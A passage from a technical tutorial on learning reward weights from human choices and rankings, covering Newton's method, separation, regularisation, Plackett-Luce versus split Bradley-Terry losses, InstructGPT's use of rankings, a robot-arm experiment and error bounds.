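The computation starts at w = (0, 0), where each option has a probability of one third and the expected number of picks is 3.33 for each. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed picks minus the expected picks, (5 − 3.33, 3 − 3.33) = (1.67, −0.33). A step along the gradient raises w₁ and lowers w₂.

Newton's method takes the curvature into account as well. At the starting point, the Hessian of the loss is ten times the covariance matrix of a single pick:

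| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2.22 | −1.11 |
| w₂ | −1.11 | 2.22 |

Its inverse has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.3 off it. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse gives the step: 0.6 × 1.67 − 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.9 for w₁, and 0.3 × 1.67 − 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.3 for w₂. w₂ goes up even though its own component of the gradient was negative, because Newton's method accounts for the fact that raising w₁ takes expected picks away from B as well as from C.

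| Newton steps taken | w₁ | w₂ | Expected picks of A, B, C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | −10.986 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 5.11, 2.81, 2.08 | −10.306 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.407 | 5.00, 3.00, 2.00 | −10.297 |
| Exact answer | 0.916 | 0.405 | 5, 3, 2 | −10.297 |

The weights can be solved for exactly here because two weights are enough to match the observed shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The odds of A against C must be 5 to 2, so w₁ = ln 2.5, and the odds of B against C must be 3 to 2, so w₂ = ln 1.5. With more queries and different options in each, this shortcut is not available, but Newton's method works the same way.

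The inverse of the Hessian at the minimum approximates the variance of the estimates. Here it gives w₁ a variance of 0.7 and w₂ a variance of 0.833, so the standard errors are 0.84 and 0.91, about as large as the weights. A rough 95% interval for w₁ runs from −0.72 to 2.56. This includes zero, so the ten answers don't establish that this person likes A better than C. The variance of w₁ equals 1/5 + 1/2, the sum of the reciprocals of the numbers of picks of A and C, so most of it comes from C having been picked only twice.

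If the person had ranked the three options instead of picking only their favorite, each answer would also have included a choice between the remaining two. At w = (0, 0), picking A adds (0.67, −0.33) to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Ranking the options A, B, C adds a further (0, 0.5) for the choice of B over C, which brings the total to (0.67, 0.17).

### When no finite maximum exists

Now suppose the person picks A six times, B four times and C never. Raising both weights by the same amount makes C less probable and leaves the odds of A against B unchanged, so it always improves the fit. The log-likelihood rises towards −6.73 but never reaches it, so no finite weight vector is best, a situation statisticians call separation.

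Newton's method doesn't detect this problem. Once the weights are large, each step adds about 1 to both, so they never converge. A program that stops when the gradient falls below one millionth would return weights of about 15 or 16, and a different tolerance would give different weights. The problem shows up as enormous standard errors, because the curvature vanishes as C's probability goes to zero. The difference w₁ − w₂ still converges to ln 1.5.

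Separation occurs when there is a direction v such that, in every query, the chosen option's value of v·φ is at least as high as every other option's, and in at least one query it is strictly higher than some other option's. Moving w along v then always improves the fit, so the loss has no finite minimum. If the weights are identified and no such v exists, the loss has exactly one finite minimum. A linear program can check whether such a v exists. The condition is simpler when each item has its own score. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2019) gives it for pairwise comparisons. A finite maximum of the likelihood exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that beat an item in the other.

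Separation isn't rare in reward learning. If a person's true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, at least one option goes unpicked in about 14% of sets of ten answers. Separation is more likely when people choose carefully, because if someone always picks the better option, the true weight vector ranks every picked option above its rivals. Having many features also makes it more likely. If the feature differences between the picked options and their rivals are linearly independent, some v has a dot product of 1 with each of them. Fewer than 4,096 pairwise comparisons, fitted with the 4,096 features of a language model's last hidden layer, will normally be separable whatever the labellers answered.

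### Bounds and penalties

There are two common repairs. Zhu and colleagues minimise the loss only over weight vectors of length at most B, a set on which a minimum always exists. Schacht and colleagues instead add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the minimum exists and is unique even under separation and even with unidentified features. For six picks of A, four of B and none of C, it gives:

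| λ | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ − w₂ | Fitted probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 2.10 | 0.42 | 4.6% |
| 0.01 | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.8% |

The answers determine the last difference, which barely changes as λ varies. The overall level of the weights, and therefore C's estimated probability, depends almost entirely on λ. Bounding the length of w has the same effect as a penalty, because under separation the best permitted w always lies on the boundary. A bound of 3.28 would reproduce the row for λ = 0.1.

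With a penalty, expected and observed totals no longer match at the minimum. Instead, the observed totals minus the expected totals equal λw. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) derive this condition for pairwise comparisons in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, and it carries over to K options. In the first row of the table, the person picked A 6 times and the expected number of picks under the model is 4.94. The difference of 1.06 is the weight on A.

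Scheid and colleagues use both repairs. They assume that the true weight vector has a length of at most 1, and first fit with a penalty but no bound. If the estimate is longer than 1, they replace it with the weight vector of length at most 1 whose expected feature totals, plus the penalty term, are closest to those of the unbounded fit, rather than just shortening it. They measure closeness using the inverse of a matrix that records how much data each direction has, so directions with plenty of data affect the result differently from directions with little.

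The penalty has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the learner initially believes that each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The negative log of this prior density is (λ/2)‖w‖² plus a constant, so the penalised minimum is the most probable weight vector given the answers, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Setting λ = 1 amounts to believing that most weights lie between −2 and 2, and setting λ = 0.01 that most lie between −20 and 20.

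Such a belief makes sense only in relation to the units of the features. If a designer measures distance in kilometres instead of metres, the weight on distance grows by a factor of 1,000 and the penalty on it by a factor of a million. Designers therefore usually rescale every feature to a similar spread first. The penalty's effect also depends on whether the loss is a sum over the n queries, as in Schacht and colleagues' formula, or an average, as in Zhu and colleagues' ranking loss. A penalty of λ on the average is equivalent to a penalty of nλ on the sum, so if λ is fixed and the loss is an average, the prior tightens as data accumulate.

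A penalty can change trade-offs as well as shrink weights. For the original data, with five, three and two picks, λ = 1 reduces the weights from 0.92 and 0.41 to 0.53 and 0.10. This raises the ratio of A's advantage over C to B's advantage over C from a little more than two to more than five. Ten answers are too few to outweigh a prior of this strength. One way to choose λ is to set some queries aside, fit the weights to the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the held-out answers.

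### The algorithm, step by step

For a few dozen features or fewer, Newton's method with a penalty is hard to beat:

1. Compute φ(τ) for every trajectory, and rescale the features to a similar spread. Expand each ranking into K − 1 best-of choices.
2. Start from w = 0.
3. For each query, compute the rewards w·φ, subtract the largest of them from all (which changes no probability but prevents numerical overflow), exponentiate and normalise.
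4. Add up the gradient, expected minus observed features plus λw, and the Hessian, the sum of the feature covariances plus λ on the diagonal.
5. Solve the linear system "Hessian × step = −gradient" for the step. Halve the step until it reduces the loss by a reasonable amount, then take it.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the gradient is close to zero. Report w, and the square roots of the diagonal of the inverse Hessian as approximate standard errors.

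The halving in step 5 is needed because convexity guarantees that there is only one minimum, but not that a full Newton step moves towards it. In the ten-choice example, starting from (5, 5) instead of (0, 0) puts the method where the loss is nearly linear, and a full step would move both weights to about −54.

An iteration takes on the order of nKd operations for the rewards and the gradient, nKd² for the Hessian and d³ for the linear system. With 1,000 queries, four options and seven features, nKd² is 196,000, and a laptop finishes the fit in a fraction of a second. Rankings need not take more computation than best-of choices, since a program can work up from last place and get each denominator by adding one term to the previous one.

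The last layer of a language model can supply thousands of features. With 4,096 features and 100,000 queries of four options each, the Hessian has nearly 17 million entries and takes almost seven trillion operations to fill, while the gradient takes fewer than two billion. People use methods that need only gradients for problems of that size.

### Other ways to reach the minimum

Each step of plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. In the ten-choice example, the curvature of the loss never exceeds 5, so 1/5 is a safe multiple. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent then needs between 35 and 40 steps to bring both weights within 0.001 of the answer, while Newton's method needs three. Quasi-Newton methods lie between the two, as they approximate the curvature from successive gradients. *Modelling rankings in R* compares three algorithms: iterative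 scaling, which uses no derivatives, standard BFGS, and L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that stores only the last few gradients. L-BFGS was typically the fastest, but the paper's package uses iterative scaling by default because it is reliable.

Statisticians who work with rankings have a method of their own, the minorise-maximise (MM) scheme that David Hunter worked out for the Plackett-Luce model in 2004. It applies when every item has a free score v = exp(r) and no features. The difficulty in the log-likelihood is the logarithm of a sum of scores, which ties all the items together. Hunter's scheme removes it with the inequality that *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) sets out:

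−log x ≥ 1 − log y − x/y, with equality when x = y.

Let y be the sum of the current scores in a choice set and x the sum of the new ones. Replacing each −log x in the log-likelihood with the right-hand side of −log x ≥ 1 − log y − x/y gives a lower bound that equals the log-likelihood at the current scores. Each item's score appears in separate terms of this bound, so the maximum has a closed form. An item's new score is its number of wins divided by the sum of 1/y over all the choice sets that contained it. Raising the bound also raises the log-likelihood, and the method needs no step size.

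For the ten choices, the scores start at 1. Every choice set has y = 3, so the new scores are 5/(10/3) = 1.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C. The ratios of A and B to C are 2.5 and 1.5, which is the exact answer. One step is enough only because all ten queries showed the same options. With overlapping sets the scheme needs many rounds, and Vojnovic and colleagues prove that its speed is within constant factors of gradient descent's. The number of rounds depends on how well the comparisons connect the items, since information about the relative scores of two distant items has to pass through every link between them.

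They also found that the Bayesian version, in which each score has a Gamma prior, can be slow to compute. Only the prior determines the common level of the rewards, and if the prior is weak, both MM and gradient descent can approach that level arbitrarily slowly. A weak prior can therefore make the computation much slower than no prior. They fix this by rescaling all the scores after every round. A weak L2 penalty on linear weights slows gradient descent in the same way in any direction that the data do not determine, but Newton's method is largely unaffected because it divides by the curvature.

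Several other algorithms solve the same item-score problem. *Spectral Survival Analysis* describes one by Maystre and Grossglauser, which sets the gradient to zero to get the equations for the long-run distribution of a Markov chain. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) takes two iterative methods for pairs, Zermelo's from 1929 and a more recent one by Newman, and extends them to rankings. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* shows that Hunter's MM algorithm is algebraically the same as Sinkhorn's algorithm, which scales a matrix so that its rows and columns have given totals. The paper's timings disagree with those of Maystre and Grossglauser, who found MM slower than their own method, so published speed rankings deserve some caution.

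These algorithms are of limited use for trajectories. A person usually sees a given trajectory in only one query, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each trajectory. Features let choices about some trajectories inform the scores of others. But when the scores have the form exp(w·φ), all the options share the same weights, so Hunter's lower bound no longer splits into separate problems. Another surrogate works with features. It replaces each covariance matrix in the Hessian with an upper bound that doesn't depend on w, so the program inverts the resulting matrix only once, and no step can increase the loss. In the ten-choice example, the first step of this method leads to (0.6, 0.2), which is two thirds of the Newton step.

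### Keeping the whole posterior

Maximum likelihood returns one weight vector. Robotics papers more often use a posterior distribution, in which the probability of each w is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the answers. A common prior is uniform over weight vectors of length at most 1. The posterior rarely has a closed form, so programs represent it with a few hundred or a few thousand samples. The Metropolis algorithm draws them by proposing a small random change to w and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the new w fits the answers. Because the loss is convex, the posterior under this prior or a Gaussian one has a single peak, so the sampler doesn't need to jump between separate regions.

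In the example with free scores, the posterior can be computed exactly under a prior that makes all combinations of the three choice probabilities equally likely. For the person who picked A six times, B four times and C never, the posterior density of the weights peaks at w = (1.95, 1.61), which would be the maximum likelihood estimate if the person had picked each option once more. The posterior mean is (2.45, 2.08), and the standard deviations are 1.34 and 1.37. The mean exceeds the peak because the answers rule out low weights but hardly limit high ones. A point estimate with symmetric error bars would miss this asymmetry. For larger problems, *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) gives a sampler for Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models with one score per item. It introduces extra random variables that make each score easy to draw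 given the rest, and shows that Hunter's scheme uses the same construction to find a maximum.

Finding the trajectory with the highest expected reward requires only the posterior mean of w, because the expected value of w·φ(τ) is the mean of w times φ(τ). With hundreds of answers and few features, this mean nearly equals the maximum-likelihood estimate. The full posterior is useful when answers are scarce, when a planner should avoid behaviour whose reward is uncertain, or when the learner chooses its next question. It can be approximated with little computation by a normal distribution centred on the penalised estimate, with the inverse of the penalised Hessian as its covariance.

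### What a neural network reward takes away

If a neural network with parameters θ computes the reward, the loss has the same form, with r_θ(τ) in place of w·φ(τ). It is still convex as a function of the rewards, but no longer as a function of the parameters. For a single query, the Hessian becomes

covariance of ∇r_θ under the choice probabilities + sum over j of (pⱼ − yⱼ)∇²r_θ(τⱼ),

where yⱼ is 1 for the option the person picked and 0 for the others. With a linear reward, ∇²r is zero and only the covariance remains. With a network the extra term can be negative and larger than the covariance, so the loss can curve downwards.

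When the reward is a neural network, the loss may not be convex in the weights. Suppose the reward is abx, where x is one feature and a and b are weights in successive layers, and the person picks an option with x = 1 over one with x = 0. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−ab)). It equals 0.31 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 0.69 at their midpoint (0, 0), where a convex function could be at most 0.31. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent started there would never move.

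With a neural network, a zero gradient doesn't prove that the fit is the best available, and the result can depend on the random starting point. Katz and colleagues' forty training runs for each driver therefore made sense for their network, but would have been pointless with hand-written features alone. A standard error for an individual parameter also means little, because different parameters can define the same reward function, as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do, and larger networks have vast numbers of such duplicates.

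Zhu and colleagues show that, for pairwise comparisons, part of the theory still holds when the reward is a neural network. With unlimited data, the true parameters still minimise the expected loss. For finite data, they assume limits on the network's output, gradient and second derivative, and obtain an error bound with an additional term proportional to the limit on the second derivative. This term doesn't shrink as answers accumulate, and they leave open whether a better bound exists. The error itself may still shrink to zero, and large reward models often predict held-out preferences well. Freezing every layer of a trained network except the last and refitting that layer's weights makes the problem convex again and gives those weights a usable Hessian.

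## How does this compare with pairwise Bradley-Terry reward modelling?

With two options, the softmax choice model is the Bradley-Terry model, so the loss, the gradient and Newton's method from the previous section apply to pairs unchanged. What differs is where the pairs come from. People use the word "pairwise" for three practices:

- **Two-option questions.** The person sees two trajectories and picks one, then sees another two. Each comparison is a separate answer.
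- **Splitting a ranking.** The person ranks K trajectories, and the learner records all K(K − 1)/2 pairs that the order implies.
- **Splitting a best-of-K choice.** The person picks one trajectory, and the learner records that it beat each of the K − 1 others.

If the passenger ranks the three simulations A, B, C, splitting gives A over B, A over C and B over C. If the passenger only picks A, splitting gives A over B and A over C, but no comparison of B with C. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives one formula for both cases, in which a person who names the best m of K options in order supplies m(2K − m − 1)/2 pairs.

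For two-option questions, the Bradley-Terry likelihood is the true likelihood of the data. If an answer to a question with more options is split into pairs, the likelihood is no longer exact, because it treats those pairs as independent answers.

### Why split data can still give the right weights

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true weights as answers accumulate. Write w₀ for the true weights and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A person choosing between i and j then picks i with probability q = σ(w₀·(φᵢ − φⱼ)). If a fitted model gives that outcome the probability m, its expected loss on the comparison is

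−q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m),

which is smallest at m = q. For two-option questions, w₀ therefore minimises the expected loss on every comparison at once.

A ranking contains every pair of its options exactly once. Under the Plackett-Luce model, i ranks above j with the same probability q as in a two-option question, so w₀ again minimises the expected loss on each pair. The pairs depend on each other, since A over B and B over C imply A over C. But expected values add even when the terms are dependent, so w₀ also minimises the expected total loss. With many rankings, the average loss approaches its expected value and its minimiser approaches w₀, provided that the feature differences identify the weights. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) uses the same property of the model to justify the split loss, which it treats as a quasi-likelihood.

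With a best-of-K choice, the pair (i, j) enters the data only if i or j won. If their probabilities of winning are pᵢ and pⱼ, this happens with probability pᵢ + pⱼ, and the winner is then i with probability

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)] = q.

The expected loss on the pair is (pᵢ + pⱼ) times the expression above. That factor does not depend on the fitted weights, so w₀ still minimizes the loss. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) gives confidence intervals for win rates computed this way. The intervals hold even if the learner picks each choice set based on earlier data.

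The proof for best-of-K choices needs IIA, because it equates the odds of i against j within the choice set with their odds in a two-option question. Suppose the passenger is torn between A and B, and the designer adds a clip B′ that is almost a copy of B. Between A and B alone, the passenger picks each half the time. Offered all three, the passenger still picks A half the time and divides the other half between the twins. When ranking, the passenger keeps the twins together, so A comes first half the time and last half the time. With unlimited answers, the fits are:

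| Data and loss | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|
| Two-option questions | 0 |
| Rankings, split into pairs | 0 |
| Rankings, Plackett-Luce likelihood | −0.25 |
| Best-of-three choices, split or not | 0.69 |

Best-of-three choices make A look twice as attractive as B, and no amount of data corrects this. Split rankings avoid this error, even though the Plackett-Luce model assumes IIA at every pick and IIA fails in this example. The proof for rankings used only the probabilities of pairs, and those are right here.

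Splitting rankings into pairs is also less sensitive to how the person ranks. Someone who removes the worst trajectory first, as in the first section, does not follow the Plackett-Luce model but still puts i above j with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so splitting remains consistent. The Plackett-Luce estimate is inconsistent in this case. For example, with three options whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2, and a true weight of 1, it converges to about 0.95.

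### When no Bradley-Terry model fits

If the features omit something that affects the choices, there may be no weights that match the true pair probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the pairwise loss then gives the closest available Bradley-Terry model. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and fitted pair probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the pair probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley-Terry model was correct and 6.6 when it was not, though the learned scores approached their target in both cases.

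Because the average depends on how often each pair appears, different ways of collecting pairs lead to different wrong weights. In the earlier example, the passenger's fastest clip always contains hard braking, which the designer left out of the features. The softmax likelihood for best-of-three choices gives a speed weight of 0.18 instead of 1. Splitting the same choices into pairs gives 0.21, and asking about all three pairs equally often gives 0.24. A designer with plenty of answers can check the model by fitting the same choices both ways, since a gap larger than sampling error means that the model is wrong somewhere.

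### Answers that should not be split

Splitting an incomplete ranking into pairs can bias the reward estimates even when people follow the Plackett-Luce model perfectly. Suppose the passenger is asked only which of three clips, A, B and C, is worst, and the learner records that each of the other two beat it. If the clips' chances of first place are 50%, 30% and 20%, their chances of last place are 16%, 32.5% and 51%. The recorded pairs then favour A over C by 3.2 to 1, whereas the true odds are 2.5 to 1. The learner therefore estimates the gap between the rewards of A and C as 1.16 instead of 0.92, and collecting more answers does not correct the error.

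A and B enter the data as a pair only when one of them came last, and under this model the odds of coming last are not the inverse of the odds of coming first. Pairs avoid this problem when the learner knows which options remained at each pick and records that the picked option beat each of them. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports that it is common to take every possible pair from a partial ranking and weight them all equally, and warns that the error of this method can stay above zero even with infinite data. Pairs are tempting because the exact likelihood can take far more computation. If a person reveals only which item came in p-th place, the exact likelihood has to consider (p − 1)! orders of the items above it, which is 362,880 for tenth place.

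### Twenty pairs from ten choices

In the ten-choice example of the previous section, a person picked A five times, B three times and C twice. Splitting each choice into winner-loser pairs gives 20 comparisons:

| Pair | Wins | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 to 3 | ln(5/3) = 0.51 |
| A against C | 5 to 2 | ln(5/2) = 0.92 |
| B against C | 3 to 2 | ln(3/2) = 0.41 |

The first log-odds equals the second minus the third, so one pair of weights matches all three rows. It is the same pair as before, w₁ = 0.92 and w₂ = 0.41.

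The standard errors do change. The curvature of the pairwise loss is the sum of the variances of the 20 comparisons, which gives the matrix

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 3.30 | −1.88 |
| w₂ | −1.88 | 3.08 |

Inverting it gives standard errors of 0.68 and 0.71, but the correct values are 0.84 and 0.91. The first pair is too small because the calculation treats the person's ten choices as 20 separate two-option questions. A single pick of A, for example, produced both "A over B" and "A over C".

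The remedy is to sum the gradient over all the pairs from each query before measuring how much it varies across queries. The variance of the estimate is approximately H⁻¹MH⁻¹, known as the sandwich formula, where H is the Hessian of the pairwise loss and M is the sum over queries of the outer product of each query's gradient with itself. In the example, the formula recovers 0.84 and 0.91 exactly.

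The same overcounting also affects any method that weighs the data against a penalty or a prior. With a penalty of λ = 1, the original ten choices gave weights of 0.53 and 0.10, while the split data give 0.60 and 0.16, because splitting makes the same data count as more evidence relative to the penalty. A Bayesian posterior computed from the pairs will be too narrow. If a designer tests the model on held-out data, whole queries have to be held out together, since otherwise the test set contains pairs from queries that also supplied training pairs.

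### How much precision splitting loses

In the ten-choice example, the split and unsplit estimates are the same, so splitting only makes the standard errors wrong. With rankings, splitting generally makes the estimate less precise too. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates approach a normal distribution around the true weights as the number of rankings grows. The estimate from the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has a variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information, and the estimate from the split loss has a sandwich variance. The sandwich variance can't be smaller, because with enough data no estimator of this type has a lower variance than the one that maximizes the true likelihood.

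The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, but the case of a single feature and K options with equal rewards is easy to work out. Every order is then equally likely. Let s² be the variance of the feature's values among the options (dividing by K − 1). A pick from m remaining options adds (1 − 1/m)s² to the Fisher information on average, so a full ranking adds (K − H_K)s², where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

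In the split loss, the option in place k wins K − k pairs and loses k − 1, so its feature enters the gradient with the coefficient (K + 1 − 2k)/2. The gradient has a variance of K(K² − 1)s²/12 and the curvature is K(K − 1)s²/4. Dividing the variance by the square of the curvature gives, for n rankings,

variance after splitting = 4(K + 1) / [3K(K − 1)s²n],

variance with the full likelihood = 1 / [(K − H_K)s²n].

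The table compares them, and also shows by what factor the standard errors are too small if the learner treats the pairs as independent.

| Options | Extra rankings needed to make up for splitting | Understated errors, split rankings | Understated errors, split best-of-K choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 14% | 1.83 | 2.12 |

The extra variance grows with K but never exceeds a third when the rewards are equal. Unequal rewards change the figures somewhat. For three options with feature values 0, 1 and 2 and a weight of 1, the extra variance is 6%, compared with 4% when the rewards are equal.

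Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and varied the number of samples from 10 to 500. Both estimates converged, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its lead was larger with nine options than with four. The simulated answers came from a Plackett-Luce model with known features, which is the setting in which the full likelihood is bound to do well eventually. (Their finite-sample bounds favour splitting, but they attribute this to a loose proof for the full likelihood.)

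So for small K, using the full likelihood would probably save a few per cent of the labelling budget, if people rank from the top and their choices satisfy IIA. The bias from a wrong ranking model could easily be larger, and it doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

### What OpenAI did with its rankings

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the best-known example of splitting rankings into pairs. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs across the 33,000 training prompts.

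OpenAI asked for rankings to collect comparisons faster. When its researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. A response from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling it can contribute to eight separate updates of the network, and this model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once. The researchers then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch element, so that they contribute to a single update. The model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy and log loss on validation data improved considerably. Training also took less computation, because the network processes each response only once. Nine responses need nine forward passes, whereas the paper counts 36 when the pairs are processed separately.

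This overfitting occurs when training large networks. In the linear model, the fit reaches the same minimum whatever the order of the pairs.

None of these reasons favours pairs over the Plackett-Luce likelihood, which also needs only one score per response and handles a prompt in a single update. The paper doesn't compare the two. It starts from the pairwise loss used in earlier summarisation work, where labellers compared two outputs at a time, and extends it to rankings.

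The loss divides each prompt's total by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses has the same weight as a ranking of four. Without the division, it would have six times the weight. By the variances worked out above, the best weight for a ranking of nine is three times that for a ranking of four when the responses are about equally good. Any fixed weights keep the estimate consistent, so the choice of weights affects only its precision.

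### Several responses per prompt in 2025 and 2026

Pairs remain the default for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook whose current text covers models released in 2026, calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind and builds its chapter on reward modelling around it. It mentions comparisons among more than two responses only in brackets. It also says the usual practice is still to train for a single epoch to avoid overfitting. A textbook describes common practice, and individual companies may do something different with their own data.

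The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two established ways to learn from rankings, using the Plackett-Luce likelihood or splitting each ranking into pairs, and gives published examples of both. It notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but require more effort from annotators. Annotators can also give more information about a single pair by saying how strongly they prefer one response. Some systems convert that answer into a margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's, or into a label between 0 and 1.

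*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Plackett-Luce model, partly because it suits GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates a group of responses to each prompt and ranks them. It also argues that ranking five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs. Both arguments are reasonable. However, Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry both depend only on differences in reward, so the guide is wrong to claim that models trained on rankings learn an absolute reward scale while pairwise models learn only differences. OpenAI had to set the level of its reward model separately, by shifting it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average, and would still have needed to do so if it had trained on the full ranking likelihood.

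When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers don't need comparisons. An outcome reward model learns from a correct or incorrect label on each response, however many responses there are to a prompt. Some researchers instead pair correct responses with incorrect ones and train on the pairs, which the textbook classes as ordinary Bradley-Terry modelling. The pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model if each response is independently correct with probability σ(r), because the probability that i is correct and j is not, divided by the probability of the reverse, is then exp(rᵢ − rⱼ).

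### A test on a robot arm

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs compared the losses on a simulated robot arm in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026). A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced the human and ranked camera images by how far the task had progressed. The images were single frames drawn at random from everything the arm had done so far, so the labels concern moments rather than whole trajectories. A network learned a reward from the labels, and the arm learned to maximise it.

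The arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, divided into 200 rounds. The first 18 rounds were a warm-up without labels, and in each later round the learner sent four groups of images to be labelled. The researchers trained on rankings of three, four and five images, using either the Plackett-Luce likelihood or all the pairs each ranking implies. They also tested two methods that show two images at a time, a plain comparison and the earlier RL-VLM-F, which asks for a written analysis before the label. They ran each method with five random seeds, and the table gives the average final success rate with standard errors.

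| Method | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, K = 3 | 74 ± 10.7 | 40 ± 16.4 | 22 ± 5.6 |
| Split rankings, K = 3 | 83 ± 3.4 | 44 ± 18.7 | 36 ± 13.2 |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 4 | 86 ± 3.7 | 48 ± 19.3 | 41 ± 18.4 |
| Split rankings, K = 4 | 84 ± 9.1 | 52 ± 16.0 | 45 ± 8.2 |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 5 | 81 ± 10.2 | 54 ± 13.2 | 26 ± 6.2 |
| Split rankings, K = 5 | 89 ± 7.1 | 47 ± 22.0 | 7 ± 4.4 |
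| Two images, plain comparison | 89 ± 5.1 | 39 ± 20.5 | 38 ± 15.9 |
| Two images, RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 4.9 | 39 ± 16.2 | 28 ± 12.3 |
| Oracle baseline | 86 ± 10.4 | 100 ± 0.0 | 88 ± 8.0 |

Split rankings did better than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine matched comparisons, with an average success rate of 54% against 52%. Only one of the nine differences reached the usual threshold for significance, and it favoured Plackett-Luce, on the button task with five images (p = 0.045). Correcting for multiple tests raises that p-value to 0.405. The abstract is more favourable to Plackett-Luce, reporting that in every task at least one ranking size matched or beat the other methods. That comparison uses the best of three ranking sizes for Plackett-Luce, and on the drawer task even the best one scored below both two-image methods.

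Five runs are too few to settle the question. In a further experiment on the drawer task, the learner sent one group of three images per round instead of four groups. Plackett-Luce succeeded 49% of the time and split rankings 55%, with individual runs of both ranging from complete failure to 85% or more. Plain comparisons of two images succeeded 89% of the time with four times as many calls to the labelling model, but even the gap between 49% and 89% was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). An advantage of the size that theory predicts for three to five options would therefore go undetected here.

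Perhaps more surprisingly, the table shows no clear benefit from ranking five images instead of comparing two, even though a ranking supplies ten times as many pairs for the same number of calls. On the door and button tasks, the oracle baseline did far better than every method that learned from the labels, which suggests that the quality of the labels or of the learned reward limited the arm's performance more than the choice of loss did.

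Other comparisons of the two losses are also mixed. Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting was faster to compute than the Plackett-Luce likelihood and performed better in experiments on the same rankings. They also cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Plackett-Luce model is the more robust of the two when preferences are nearly deterministic, so that small changes in some probabilities can greatly alter others.

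## How much data is needed, and does showing more options help?

A designer needs about four times as many answers to halve the error in the weights. Reaching a given accuracy takes more answers when there are more features. Questions with more options usually give the learner more information, but they take the person longer to answer. The gain in information is large for rankings and small for best-of-K choices.

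### The error bound, term by term

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for two-option questions that holds for any finite number of answers. Write w₀ for the true weights, ŵ for the maximum-likelihood estimate and xᵢ for the difference between the two feature vectors in query i. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w₀‖ ≤ C · √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

With λ = 0, the square of the left side is the average of ((ŵ − w₀)·xᵢ)² over the queries. Each term is the squared error in the predicted reward gap between a query's two options, so the left side is the typical error in those gaps, not the ordinary distance between the two weight vectors. Directions in which the options never differed contribute nothing to it, so the weights in those directions can be completely wrong even if the bound is small.

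The terms on the right side are:

- **d + log(1/δ).** Each feature adds one unit. Extra confidence is cheap: with four features, this term is 7 for δ = 5% and 10.9 for δ = 0.1%.
- **n.** The number of queries appears under a square root, hence the factor of four above.
- **γ.** This is the smallest variance that an answer can have, 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)), where 2LB is the largest possible gap between two rewards. (The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents, but its proof uses 2LB.)
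- **λB².** This is the price of adding λ to the data matrix when the queries miss some directions. If they span all d dimensions, λ can be zero.
- **C.** The proof leaves this constant unspecified, so the bound gives a rate of improvement but no actual number of queries.

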